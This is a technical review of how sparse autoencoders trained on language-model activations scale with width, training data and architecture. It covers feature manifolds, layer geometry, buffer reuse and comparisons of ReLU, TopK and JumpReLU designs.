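### The widest SAEs

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens. It was so large that they had to split it into 512 parts. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Longer training would probably have improved this result.

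Wider SAEs preserve more of the information the language model uses to make predictions. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the width, the amount by which the SAEs worsened the model's predictions followed a power law in the reconstruction error.

Several later projects have used much narrower dictionaries. The widest SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, August 2024) have about one million latents and were released for only a few layers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SAEs with at most 65,000 latents. Both projects covered many layers of a language model instead of concentrating their compute on one very wide SAE.

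Lieberum and colleagues found that wider SAEs gave better reconstructions at equal sparsity, and showed this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for widths from 16,000 to 524,000 latents. But greater width doesn't always help. He and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B. On the outputs of attention layers, the wider SAEs preserved the model's predictions less consistently, and at layer 2 they also explained unusually little variance.

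A wider dictionary can include every direction in a narrower one, so a worse result must come from training rather than a lack of capacity. He and colleagues suggest that the wider SAEs split stable features into less consistent pieces, but they did not test this.

### Latents that tile a manifold

Some features may vary continuously instead of being either present or absent. For example, a language model could represent the time of year as a point on a circle, with December next to January. Such a curve, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, is called a manifold. An SAE could cover the circle with four latents, one per season, or with 365, one per day. The extra latents would lower the error, but they wouldn't represent any new feature.

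In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. As they increased the number of latents from 4 to 24, each latent became active on a shorter arc and the training loss fell slightly. They could add dozens of latents before the loss levelled off.

Tiling a common manifold in this way can reduce the average error more than learning a rare feature. Suppose a circular feature occurs on one token in ten, and one more latent would lower the error on those tokens by 0.001. That latent lowers the average error by 0.0001 per token. Suppose also that an unlearned feature occurs on one token in 100,000, and one latent would remove its entire error of 1. That latent lowers the average error by only 0.00001 per token, so training favours the extra latent on the circle.

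Michaud and colleagues turned this idea into a model of how an SAE should divide its latents among features. The total loss is

Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents that represent it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains with that many latents. The nᵢ must add up to the SAE's width. The model assumes that each latent represents only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular directions, although real features overlap.

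If every feature is either present or absent, an SAE needs only one latent for each. The best SAE with n latents then learns the n most common features, and widening it adds rarer ones. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the error from the unlearned features falls as n^(−α). The error can therefore follow a power law without any manifolds, just because the remaining features become rarer.

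Now suppose that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as m^(−β) when m latents represent it. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If β is larger than α, each manifold soon has enough latents, and the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width.
- If β is smaller than α, common manifolds keep absorbing latents. The number of features found grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as n^(−β).

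With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, an SAE that is 128 times wider finds only about 30 times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α. About 97 million of the SAE's 100 million latents went to that manifold, and the SAE found only 3 million features.

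This model explains diminishing returns but not a true floor, because in it more latents always reduce the error. However, a manifold with a very small β could, like noise, produce an apparent floor over the widths researchers can train.

### Does tiling happen in real SAEs?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, but their experiments give some reasons to doubt that tiling is a large problem. They first trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres in several dimensions. With six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of only about 0.05 as the SAEs widened from 100 to 10,000 latents, which is slow enough to cause heavy tiling.

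In those tests, every point was the same distance from the centre, as though the feature always had the same strength. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. The latents formed a set of axes, with two latents pointing in opposite directions along each axis, because latent activations can't be negative. Both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs behaved this way. Features in real language models probably vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against severe tiling.

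They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope SAEs. Latents that tile a low-dimensional manifold should have neighbours that point in almost the same direction, but few latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B did. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour (1 means the same direction), but in the one SAE they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead. This is evidence against dense tiling of simple shapes such as circles. Latents on a manifold with more dimensions can be further apart, so this check could miss them.

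α is also hard to estimate for real features. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they were active, and found that frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They interpreted this as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the exponent is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative. Besides, latents need not correspond one to one with features, so their frequencies may not reflect how common the features are.

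### How scaling varies between layers

If the shape of the activations limits SAEs, width should help less at layers where that shape is more complicated. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

They measured each layer's geometry from 50,000 activations and the SAEs' errors on separate text. The two measures that matter most here are intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which activations vary locally, and curvature, which is how far the activations depart from a flat surface.

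Most layers had only two SAE widths in common, too few to estimate an error floor. Zaher and colleagues therefore began with a power law that has no floor and compared its exponent across layers. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in this exponent across layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. The error fell more slowly with width at layers with higher curvature.

Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so almost any smooth trend through the network could produce a high score. In a harder test, the researchers predicted the exponents in held-out blocks of consecutive layers from the remaining layers, excluding those next to each block. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The best formula based only on a layer's depth explained 18% in the 9B model and did worse than guessing the average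 in the 2B model. However, after the researchers subtracted a flexible curve in depth, geometry did not predict the small differences that remained.

Six layers, three in each model, had SAEs of at least three widths, so Zaher and colleagues could fit a law with a floor. At the three layers of the 2B model, the exponent fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased. Fitted with a floor, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three. The reducible error therefore fell at nearly the same rate at each layer, and the layers differed mainly in how high their floors were.

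Ignoring the floor can make the exponent look smaller than it is. Suppose the reducible part and the floor are both 0.20, and the true exponent is 0.39. Quadrupling the width lowers the reducible part to about 0.12 and the total from 0.40 to 0.32. Ignoring the floor would give an exponent of 0.17.

The three laws with a floor compare as follows:

| Language model | Source | Active latents | Exponent | Reducible error removed by doubling the width |
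|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues | 32 | 0.16 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 2B, three layers | Zaher and colleagues | 50 | 0.38–0.40 | 23–24% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, one layer | Koriagin and colleagues | 32 | 0.49 | 29% |

GPT-4 has by far the lowest exponent. This fits the finding that error falls more slowly in larger models, but the studies also used different SAE designs, layers and ranges of width. Zaher and colleagues point out that their exponents come within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value at the same relative depth, but those exponents come from a formula without a floor, while the GPT-4 exponent comes from a formula with one. When both formulas include a floor, the Gemma exponents are about twice as high as GPT-4's.

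In both Gemma models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension also had higher error floors. This is weak evidence because each model has only three layers in the comparison, and three floors would fall in a given order by chance one time in six. Insufficient training may also have affected the floors. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the SAEs with a million latents received only about a quarter of the tokens they needed, which would raise their error and make the error curve flatten too early.

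### Separating dimension from curvature

Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues created 150 artificial manifolds in which they could vary the two independently. The manifolds, 13 of them flat, had between 4 and 16 dimensions and lay in a 128-dimensional space. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on each manifold at five widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule for every width.

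The main analysis excluded flat manifolds, which the SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly, and manifolds with fewer than seven dimensions, because 32 latents can capture both the flat directions and the bending of manifolds that small. Across the remaining 113 manifolds, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, explaining 51% of its variation compared with 23% for dimension.

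With unlimited latents, a dictionary could contain a direction for every point on a curved manifold and so leave no error. Zaher and colleagues' argument that a combination of k directions must always leave some error therefore can't be strictly true. But covering a manifold that closely takes an enormous number of latents. If each point uses only its nearest latent, the squared error on a manifold with m dimensions falls roughly as n^(−2/m), where n is the number of latents. With 20 dimensions, which is within the range Zaher and colleagues measured at the six Gemma layers, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many latents. They conclude, more cautiously, that curvature leaves an error that extra width reduces only slowly at the sizes researchers can train.

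The experiment gives good evidence that curved manifolds can make extra width less effective. It doesn't test whether latents tile common manifolds at the expense of rarer features, because each SAE had only one manifold to learn. The Gemma results don't settle this either, since they describe the overall shape of a layer's activations and not the shapes of individual features. A direct test would train SAEs of different widths on data that mixes a common manifold with many rare features, and count the rare features each one finds.

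## How far do more training tokens help?

More training tokens lower an SAE's error, but narrow SAEs soon gain very little from them, while wide SAEs keep improving for longer. Individual latents take much longer to stabilize than the error does. In one experiment, SAEs trained on 50 million tokens preserved a language model's predictions almost as well as SAEs trained on 500 million. But in one of the SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, only 29% of the latents closely matched a latent in its counterpart trained on 500 million.

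The "amount of training data" can mean any of three quantities:

- Training steps are the updates that training makes to the SAE's parameters.
- The total number of activations shown is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.
- The number of unique activations is smaller than the total if training uses the same activations more than once.

The number of training steps depends heavily on batch size. Training on 500 million activations takes about 244,000 steps with the batches of 2,048 that Karvonen and colleagues used, but fewer than 4,000 with the batches of 131,072 that Gao and colleagues used for most experiments.

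The compute for training the SAE depends on the total number of tokens shown, including repeats, but the compute for running the language model and the space for storing its activations can depend on the number of unique tokens alone. One activation from Llama-3.1 8B takes up 8 kilobytes, so 1.28 billion of them need more than 10 terabytes.

### Tokens to convergence

Wider SAEs need more tokens before their error stops falling. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grows roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the width. An SAE twice as wide therefore needs 1.5 to 1.6 times as many tokens. Each token also takes twice as much compute, so training the wider SAE to convergence takes about three times as much compute in total.

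The number of training tokens, T, can't keep growing as slowly as n^0.6, where n is the number of latents. If k latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on kT/n tokens, and at that rate of growth this number shrinks as n^(−0.4). An SAE 128 times wider would train on 18 times as many tokens, but its average latent would be active on only a seventh as many. At some width, T has to start growing at least in proportion to n.

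The exponents are also uncertain because Gao and colleagues tried only a few widely spaced learning rates, and the learning rate affects how many tokens an SAE needs. In practice, they think training should ideally stop somewhere between the point that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute and convergence.

Training can take a long time partly because some features are rare. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network with enough dimensions to represent every feature separately. Some features still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Each feature was so rare that few batches contained it, and the shorter run ended before the network could learn them all.

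Lack of data can also leave latents dead. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), some latents in some of the sparsest TopK SAEs were still dead when training ended. The researchers had chosen not to reuse activations, which limited the training data.

### Scores during a training run

Karvonen and colleagues saved copies of their TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million training tokens. On many of the researchers' measures, the SAEs reached most of their final performance by 50 million tokens and improved only slowly afterwards.

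An SAE saved at 50 million tokens, partway through a longer run, would probably score worse than one from a run planned to end there. The learning rate in these runs stayed constant until the last 20% of training, then fell to zero. This final stage usually lowers the error, and the saved copy had not gone through it. For the ReLU design, the copies from 5 million tokens are even less representative of a short run, because the sparsity penalty did not reach full strength until about 10 million.

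These results may therefore understate what 50 million tokens can achieve. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that a small numerical gain can reflect a large qualitative improvement, and that wider dictionaries may be worth training for longer. The experiment also can't separate the effects of steps, total activations and unique activations, since all three increased together.

### Repeating a small set of activations

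In November 2026, Koriagin and colleagues separated the total number of training activations from the number of unique ones. They stored a set of activations, called a buffer, and trained the SAE on it repeatedly until they reached the planned total. Gao and colleagues had already reused activations, training their ReLU baselines on eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. The new question was how small the buffer could be.

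Koriagin and colleagues did 96 training runs, covering every combination of four widths, three total numbers of training activations, and eight buffer sizes. The largest buffer held as many activations as the total, so none were repeated, and the smallest held 1/128 as many. The Llama width results above also come from these runs.

Reusing a very small buffer of activations worked badly. An SAE with 16,000 latents explained 58.0% of the variance when trained for 128 passes over the same 1 million activations, compared with 63.9% when trained on 128 million different ones. Making the SAE wider barely helped, since SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 latents explained 58.7% and 58.6% with the same small buffer.

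An SAE can't learn a feature that is missing from its activation buffer, however many times it trains on that buffer. If a feature occurs on a fraction p of activations, a buffer of U independent activations misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. A buffer of 20 million activations has a 14% chance of missing a feature that occurs once in 10 million, while a buffer of 160 million has almost no chance of missing it. Real activations from the same text are correlated, so these probabilities are only a rough guide.

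Beyond a certain size, a larger buffer added little. The table gives the best explained variance for each total, and the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best result at 1.28 billion:

| Width | 128 million shown | 640 million shown | 1.28 billion shown | Sufficient buffer at 1.28 billion | Passes over the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 |
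| 32,000 | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 |
| 128,000 | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 |

Training on ten times as many tokens raised the explained variance by only 0.014 at the narrowest width, but by 0.047 at the widest. Increasing the width from 16,000 to 128,000 latents added 0.034 with the fewest training tokens and 0.067 with the most. The buffer an SAE needed grew in proportion to its number of latents, n. This is faster than the n^0.6 growth that Gao and colleagues found in the number of tokens needed for convergence.

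The table also lets us compare SAEs trained with the same compute, which is proportional to width times total activations. An SAE with 64,000 latents and 640 million activations explained 70.0% of the variance, while one with 32,000 latents and twice the data explained 68.1%. The widest SAE trained on the fewest activations used 20% less compute than the narrowest SAE trained on the most, but explained more variance (67.3% against 65.3%). Within this range, using compute for width reduced the error more than using it for data, though part of that advantage arises because choosing from a wider dictionary conveys more information.

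Whether a small buffer matches fresh data depends on how large a difference is tolerated. A difference of 0.005 is small compared with the 0.017 to 0.028 gained by doubling the width at the largest token total, but it is larger than the gain any of the three narrower SAEs got from doubling the total from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the required buffer at three of the four widths when the total was 640 million tokens.

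The levelling off appears to be general. Koriagin and colleagues also found it at an early and a late layer of Llama, in three Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. On mathematical text, an SAE with 32,000 latents needed a buffer of 80 million activations, twice as many as on ordinary web text or Python code.

Replay saves storage and language-model compute, but not SAE training compute. Suppose that producing one activation takes 7 billion operations, roughly the compute needed to run the first half of Llama-3.1 8B, and that training an SAE with 32,000 latents takes another 1.6 billion per activation. Making 32 passes over each buffer would then cut total compute almost fivefold. With 128,000 latents and eight passes, the reduction would be less than twofold, because SAE training accounts for more of the total. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

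### A law for width and data

The Llama width law is part of a broader law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to all 96 runs:

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 · D^(−0.486) − 0.440 · N^(−0.477)

EV is the explained variance, D is the width in thousands of latents, and N is the effective number of activations in millions. The two subtracted terms are the losses from limited width and limited data.

Without repetition, N is simply the number of activations shown. With repetition, it is smaller, because each further pass teaches the SAE less than the one before. If U is the number of unique activations and R the number of repeats after the first pass, then

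N = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* determines how quickly repeated activations become less useful. When R is much smaller than R*, a repeated activation is almost as useful as a new one. When R is much larger, N approaches a limit of U · (1 + R*), and further passes add almost nothing. The fitted value is R* = 103.3 · D^(−0.526), which gives about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000, so repeated passes over a buffer stop helping sooner for wider SAEs.

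Take an SAE with 32,000 latents, a buffer of 40 million activations and a total of 1.28 billion. The buffer provides 32 passes, so R = 31, and R* is 16.7. The effective number is

N = 40 · [1 + 16.7 · (1 − e^(−31/16.7))] ≈ 603 million

By this law, showing 1.28 billion activations from the buffer is worth about as much as showing 603 million fresh ones. The width term is 0.061 and the data term is 0.021, so the predicted explained variance is 0.678. Other buffer sizes give these predictions for the same total:

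| Buffer | Passes | Effective activations | Predicted explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 128 | 177 million | 0.662 |
| 40 million | 32 | 603 million | 0.678 |
| 160 million | 8 | 1.07 billion | 0.683 |
| 1.28 billion | 1 | 1.28 billion | 0.685 |

Halving the effective number of activations lowers the explained variance by less than 0.007 because the data term is already small. Limited width accounts for most of the remaining reducible error. With 1.28 billion fresh activations, doubling the width would add 0.017 to the explained variance, and doubling the data only 0.004. Either change would double the SAE's training compute.

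Because the two exponents are almost equal, the law implies that a fixed amount of SAE training compute is most effective when the width and data terms are about the same size. For 128,000 latents, this happens at about 250 million activations. The true figure is probably higher, because the law overestimates the explained variance of wide SAEs with little training. It predicts 0.686 for 128,000 latents and 128 million fresh activations, but the best SAE with that width and total number of activations reached only 0.673.

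The law is more reliable between the totals in the experiment than at the extremes. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted it to the smallest and largest totals, the law predicted the results at 640 million with a typical error of 0.003. All the fitted runs used k = 32. Changing k changes how many examples the average latent learns from, so the numbers may not apply at other sparsities.

### Interpretability scores and data

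Explained variance is a poor guide to whether people can understand the latents. In October 2026, Ghosh and Mathai used a wider range of measures to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They covered three models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B) and four SAE designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones).

To reduce the data, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each batch of fresh text. These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 80 on Gemma-2-2B:

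| Tokens | Loss recovered | Automated interpretability | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.053 |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.833 | 0.072 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.050 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.093 |

Automated interpretability measures how accurately text descriptions of the latents predict their activity. Absorption is a failure in which a general latent doesn't activate on cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead, so lower absorption is better.

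Ghosh and Mathai conclude that SAEs learn most of what they need for reconstruction early. But loss recovered is a lenient measure, so the share of the loss left unrecovered is more informative. For this SAE, that share fell from 2.1% to 1.3%, a reduction of more than a third. For the BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and the same k, it halved, from 2.0% to 1.0%.

Other scores did not improve steadily with more data, and absorption sometimes got worse. Across the ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, absorption was on average 0.098 higher with 500 million tokens than with 5 million, a difference too consistent to attribute to chance. The BatchTopK SAEs showed no clear average difference, but there were only four of them. Koriagin and colleagues also found that absorption rose with the number of unique activations at two of the three widths they checked. This may be because absorption reduces the number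 of active latents needed, which helps lower the training loss, so a better-trained SAE does it more.

The choice of activations matters as well as the number. Ghosh and Mathai tried selecting activations that were as far as possible from those already chosen. This gave higher automated interpretability scores than random selection in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. It also made the SAEs sparser. With 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE in the table had an L0 of 51, compared with 80 for random selection. Sparser SAEs often score higher on interpretability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more varied data.

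### Do SAEs with less data learn the same latents?

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different dictionaries. To compare dictionaries, Ghosh and Mathai paired every latent in an SAE trained on fewer tokens with one in the corresponding 500-million-token SAE, choosing the pairing that maximized total similarity. They did this once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions.

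A latent had a counterpart if both methods paired it with the same latent. It counted as a strict match if, in addition, both cosine similarities were above 0.7:

| Language model | Design | Strict matches, 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
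| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The values in every row rise with more data, unlike many of the interpretability scores. Having a counterpart is a much weaker condition than having a strict match. In the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 67% of latents already had a counterpart at 5 million tokens, but the counterpart could represent something quite different. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the 5-million-token SAE responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

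Some of the agreement may arise because both SAEs started from the same random directions. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and Mathai give as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the starting directions were different. If they were the same, a latent that barely moved during either run would count as a match without having learned anything. This could inflate the ReLU figures more than the BatchTopK ones if more ReLU latents stayed near their starting points.

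The percentages also lack a ceiling for comparison. Even SAEs trained on the same data differ if they start from different random values, and Ghosh and Mathai did not compare two separate 500-million-token SAEs. An overlap of 29% would be fairly close to the best possible result if two such SAEs shared only 40% of their latents, but far from it if they shared 90%.

Ghosh and Mathai prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on part of the data converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and only one dictionary achieves it. If several dictionaries do equally well, more data need not make the SAEs agree.

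### Two standards for enough data

Tens of millions of unique activations are nearly enough for reconstruction with the narrower SAEs in these experiments. They may be far too few to support a claim about a particular latent, for example that the language model has a separate feature for comparative adjectives. Ghosh and Mathai recommend choosing the amount of data to suit the purpose, and checking whether a latent reappears in other SAEs before treating it as a scientific finding.

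It is unclear whether the strict matches require more unique activations or just more training. Ghosh and Mathai write that they fixed the number of training steps and used each activation only once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because at their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations allow only about 2,400 steps, while the full data allows 244,000. If the smaller runs were that short, many latents may not have had time to converge.

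Koriagin and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the total fixed, but they did not compare individual latents between SAEs. Matching the latents in their SAEs would show whether training repeatedly on a buffer of 40 million activations produces the same dictionary as training on 1.28 billion fresh ones, or only the same error. Both studies trained one SAE per setting, so a proper test would also need several runs from different starting values.

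## How much extra width is a better design worth?

On Gemma-2-2B, switching from the original ReLU design to TopK reduces the error about as much as making a ReLU SAE nine times wider. Choosing between TopK and JumpReLU on the same model matters less than doubling the width.

Both estimates use the width-equivalent gain, which is how many times wider an SAE of the older design must be to match the newer one's error at the same L0. It is not a standard measure, and the values below are this report's calculations from published errors.

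If the older design's error falls with width n as n^(−α), then

gain = (E_old / E_new)^(1/α)

where E_old and E_new are the errors of the two designs at the same width and L0. Because α is small, the gain is very sensitive to it. Suppose a new design has a 10% lower error. If quadrupling the width cuts the older design's error by 15%, the gain is about 2.5. If quadrupling cuts it by only 7%, the gain is about 7.5. A large gain can therefore mean that the new design is much better or that the old one benefits little from width. If the older design's error levels off above the newer one's, no amount of width will close the gap.

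### From ReLU to TopK on Gemma-2-2B

The best data for this calculation come from the benchmark suite of Karvonen and colleagues. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, measured the error of these SAEs before trying to improve them. Four of their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are enough for an estimate:

| Design | Width | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
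| TopK | 4,096 | 80 | 2.067 |
| ReLU | 16,384 | 111 | 2.006 |
| ReLU | 65,536 | 127 | 1.664 |
| ReLU | 65,536 | 1,272 | 0.743 |

The errors are in the model's own units, so only their ratios matter. The ReLU SAEs have more active latents than the TopK SAE because their penalty controls L0 only indirectly. We have to correct for this before comparing them:

1. Between the two L0 values at 65,536 latents, the ReLU error falls as L0^(−0.35).
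2. At that rate, the ReLU error at an L0 of 80 would be 2.006 × (111/80)^0.35 ≈ 2.25 with 16,384 latents and 1.664 × (127/80)^0.35 ≈ 1.96 with 65,536.
3. TopK's error of 2.067 lies between these values. On a logarithmic scale it is 61% of the way from 2.25 to 1.96, so a ReLU SAE would need about 16,384 × 4^0.61 ≈ 38,000 latents to match it.
4. Dividing by TopK's 4,096 latents gives a gain of about 9.

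The second step is the weakest because it extends the ReLU curve to a lower L0 than either SAE had. The exponent seems reasonable, since on Pythia-160M the ReLU error fell as L0^(−0.34) between L0 values of 44 and 122. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.4 would give gains of about 8 and 11. Without the correction, the gain would still be a little over 3, even though the ReLU SAEs use at least 31 more latents per token.

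Dead latents may account for some of the gain. In the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 1,272, only 75% of the latents were alive. If the share is similar at lower L0, the gain in usable latents is closer to 7.

The widest ReLU SAE may have had further to improve than the others, because all the SAEs trained on the same number of tokens, but this is probably a smaller problem. In the Llama runs by Koriagin and colleagues, doubling the tokens from 640 million to 1.28 billion lowered the error by about 1% at 64,000 latents. The same improvement in the widest ReLU SAE would reduce the gain only from 9.3 to 8.7, though the reduction could be larger if ReLU SAEs converge more slowly than the BatchTopK SAEs in those runs.

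Training an SAE nine times wider on the same number of tokens takes nine times the compute. In the compute-matched test of Gated SAEs, the ReLU baseline had 50% extra width, which would lower its error by only about 4% at the rate estimated here.

### A larger gain on Pythia-160M

The gain is larger on Pythia-160M, the smaller language model in the suite. The table gives the errors at layer 8, multiplied by 100, for SAEs with a target L0 of 40. The L0 each SAE reached is in brackets.

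| Design | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.68 (44) | 3.07 (55) | 2.68 (59) |
| JumpReLU | 2.62 (38) | 2.30 (38) | 2.15 (36) |
| TopK | 2.50 (40) | 2.08 (40) | 1.82 (40) |

The narrowest TopK SAE has a lower error than the widest ReLU SAE, even though the ReLU SAE uses 19 more latents per token. Switching from ReLU to TopK therefore reduces error more than a 16-fold increase in width, the largest in the suite. The same is true at a target L0 of 80, where the narrowest TopK SAE has an error of 1.91 and the widest ReLU SAE has 2.18.

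The gain is above 16, but the data can't show by how much. Correcting the ReLU errors to an L0 of 40 and extending their trend to greater widths gives an estimate between 150 and 300. That would require a ReLU SAE with around a million latents, far beyond the widths tested, so the estimate mainly shows how quickly the measure grows when extra width helps little.

The gain is larger on Pythia than on Gemma for two reasons. After the same correction, quadrupling the width cuts ReLU's error by only 10% to 11% on Pythia, compared with 13% on Gemma. The designs also differ more on Pythia. At 4,096 latents, TopK's error is 34% lower than ReLU's, while the gain of nine on Gemma corresponds to an error about 20% lower. The suite covers only one layer of each language model, so we can't tell whether the models or the layers account for these differences.

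Dead latents explain little of the result. About 44,000 latents (67%) were alive in the widest ReLU SAE, still more than ten times as many as the narrowest TopK SAE had.

### Differences among thresholded designs

On Gemma-2-2B, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same width, with an L0 near 80, differ in error by about 3% or less. Quadrupling the width of either design cuts the error by 15% to 20%. At that rate, widening an SAE by only 20% to 30% would make up for a 3% difference.

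Even this small difference may not come from the designs. The JumpReLU SAEs had L0 values of 84 to 86, slightly above TopK's 80. The extra active latents alone would lower the error by 2% to 3%, judging by how TopK's error on Gemma falls as L0 rises from 80 to 640.

On Pythia-160M, TopK has a clearer advantage over JumpReLU, and the advantage grows with width. After a small correction for L0, a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents matches a JumpReLU SAE about 1.4 times as wide, and a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents matches one nearly four times as wide.

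Dead latents can account for most of that second figure. Only 27% of the latents in the widest JumpReLU SAE, or about 17,700, were active on the evaluation text. The TopK SAE with 16,384 latents had about 16,200 active ones. With similar numbers of active latents, the two SAEs had almost the same error at an L0 of 40 (about 2.07 and 2.08). Some of the inactive latents may represent rare features that the evaluation text did not contain.

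The JumpReLU SAEs in the original tests on Gemma 2 9B had few dead latents, but they trained on 8 billion tokens, sixteen times as many as here. JumpReLU's deficit on Pythia may therefore be due more to the training recipe than to the design.

Karvonen and colleagues compared all seven designs in their suite by the loss they recovered on Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents. Below an L0 of 100 the designs were clearly separated, in this order from best to worst:

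1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka, which gives up some reconstruction for other benefits
6. P-Annealing, which keeps the ReLU but gradually changes its penalty to resemble a count of active latents
7. ReLU

Between L0 values of 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally well, but P-Annealing and ReLU still performed worse. P-Annealing's result suggests that a better penalty helps an encoder without thresholds but doesn't make up for the lack of them.

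The order among the thresholded designs is less certain. JumpReLU was at least as good as TopK in its original tests, but it ranks below TopK here. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK usually had a lower error than TopK, but Koriagin and colleagues found the two about equal when they trained both on Llama-3.1 8B with 32,000 latents, k = 32 and 640 million tokens. TopK explained 68.1% of the variance and BatchTopK explained 68.0%.

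Doubling the width at that token total added 1.9 points. The difference between TopK and BatchTopK was only 0.04 points before rounding, about as much as making the SAE 1% to 2% wider would add. JumpReLU explained 76.3% of the variance in the same experiment, but with an L0 of about 100, so its result doesn't show which design is better.

### Does the gain grow with scale?

At an L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues found that error falls faster with width for TopK than for ReLU. Even a small difference in these rates makes the width-equivalent gain grow steadily as SAEs get wider. If ReLU's error fell as n^(−0.10) and TopK's as n^(−0.12), where n is the width, the gain would grow as n^(0.12/0.10 − 1), or n^0.2. Making the SAEs 16 times as wide would then multiply the gain by about 1.7.

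The suite from Karvonen and colleagues shows the same pattern. On Gemma, quadrupling the width cuts the error by 15% to 20% for TopK but by about 13% for ReLU after the L0 correction. If ReLU's trend continued beyond 65,536 latents, the gain would increase from about 9 for a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents to between 12 and 21 for one with 16,384. On Pythia, ReLU's error at an L0 of 40 is about 1.5 times TopK's with 4,096 latents and 1.7 times with 65,536.

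This growth may not continue indefinitely. The fits to GPT-4, Llama and Gemma suggest that thresholded SAEs approach an error floor, and the ReLU curve may have a similar one. The difference in slope may therefore partly be a difference in floors.

The gain also seems to grow with L0. At an L0 of 640 on Gemma, the TopK SAE with 4,096 latents has an error of 0.793, while interpolating between the two ReLU results at 65,536 latents gives about 0.95. The ReLU SAE has a higher error despite being 16 times as wide, so the gain is greater than 16, compared with about 9 at an L0 of 80.

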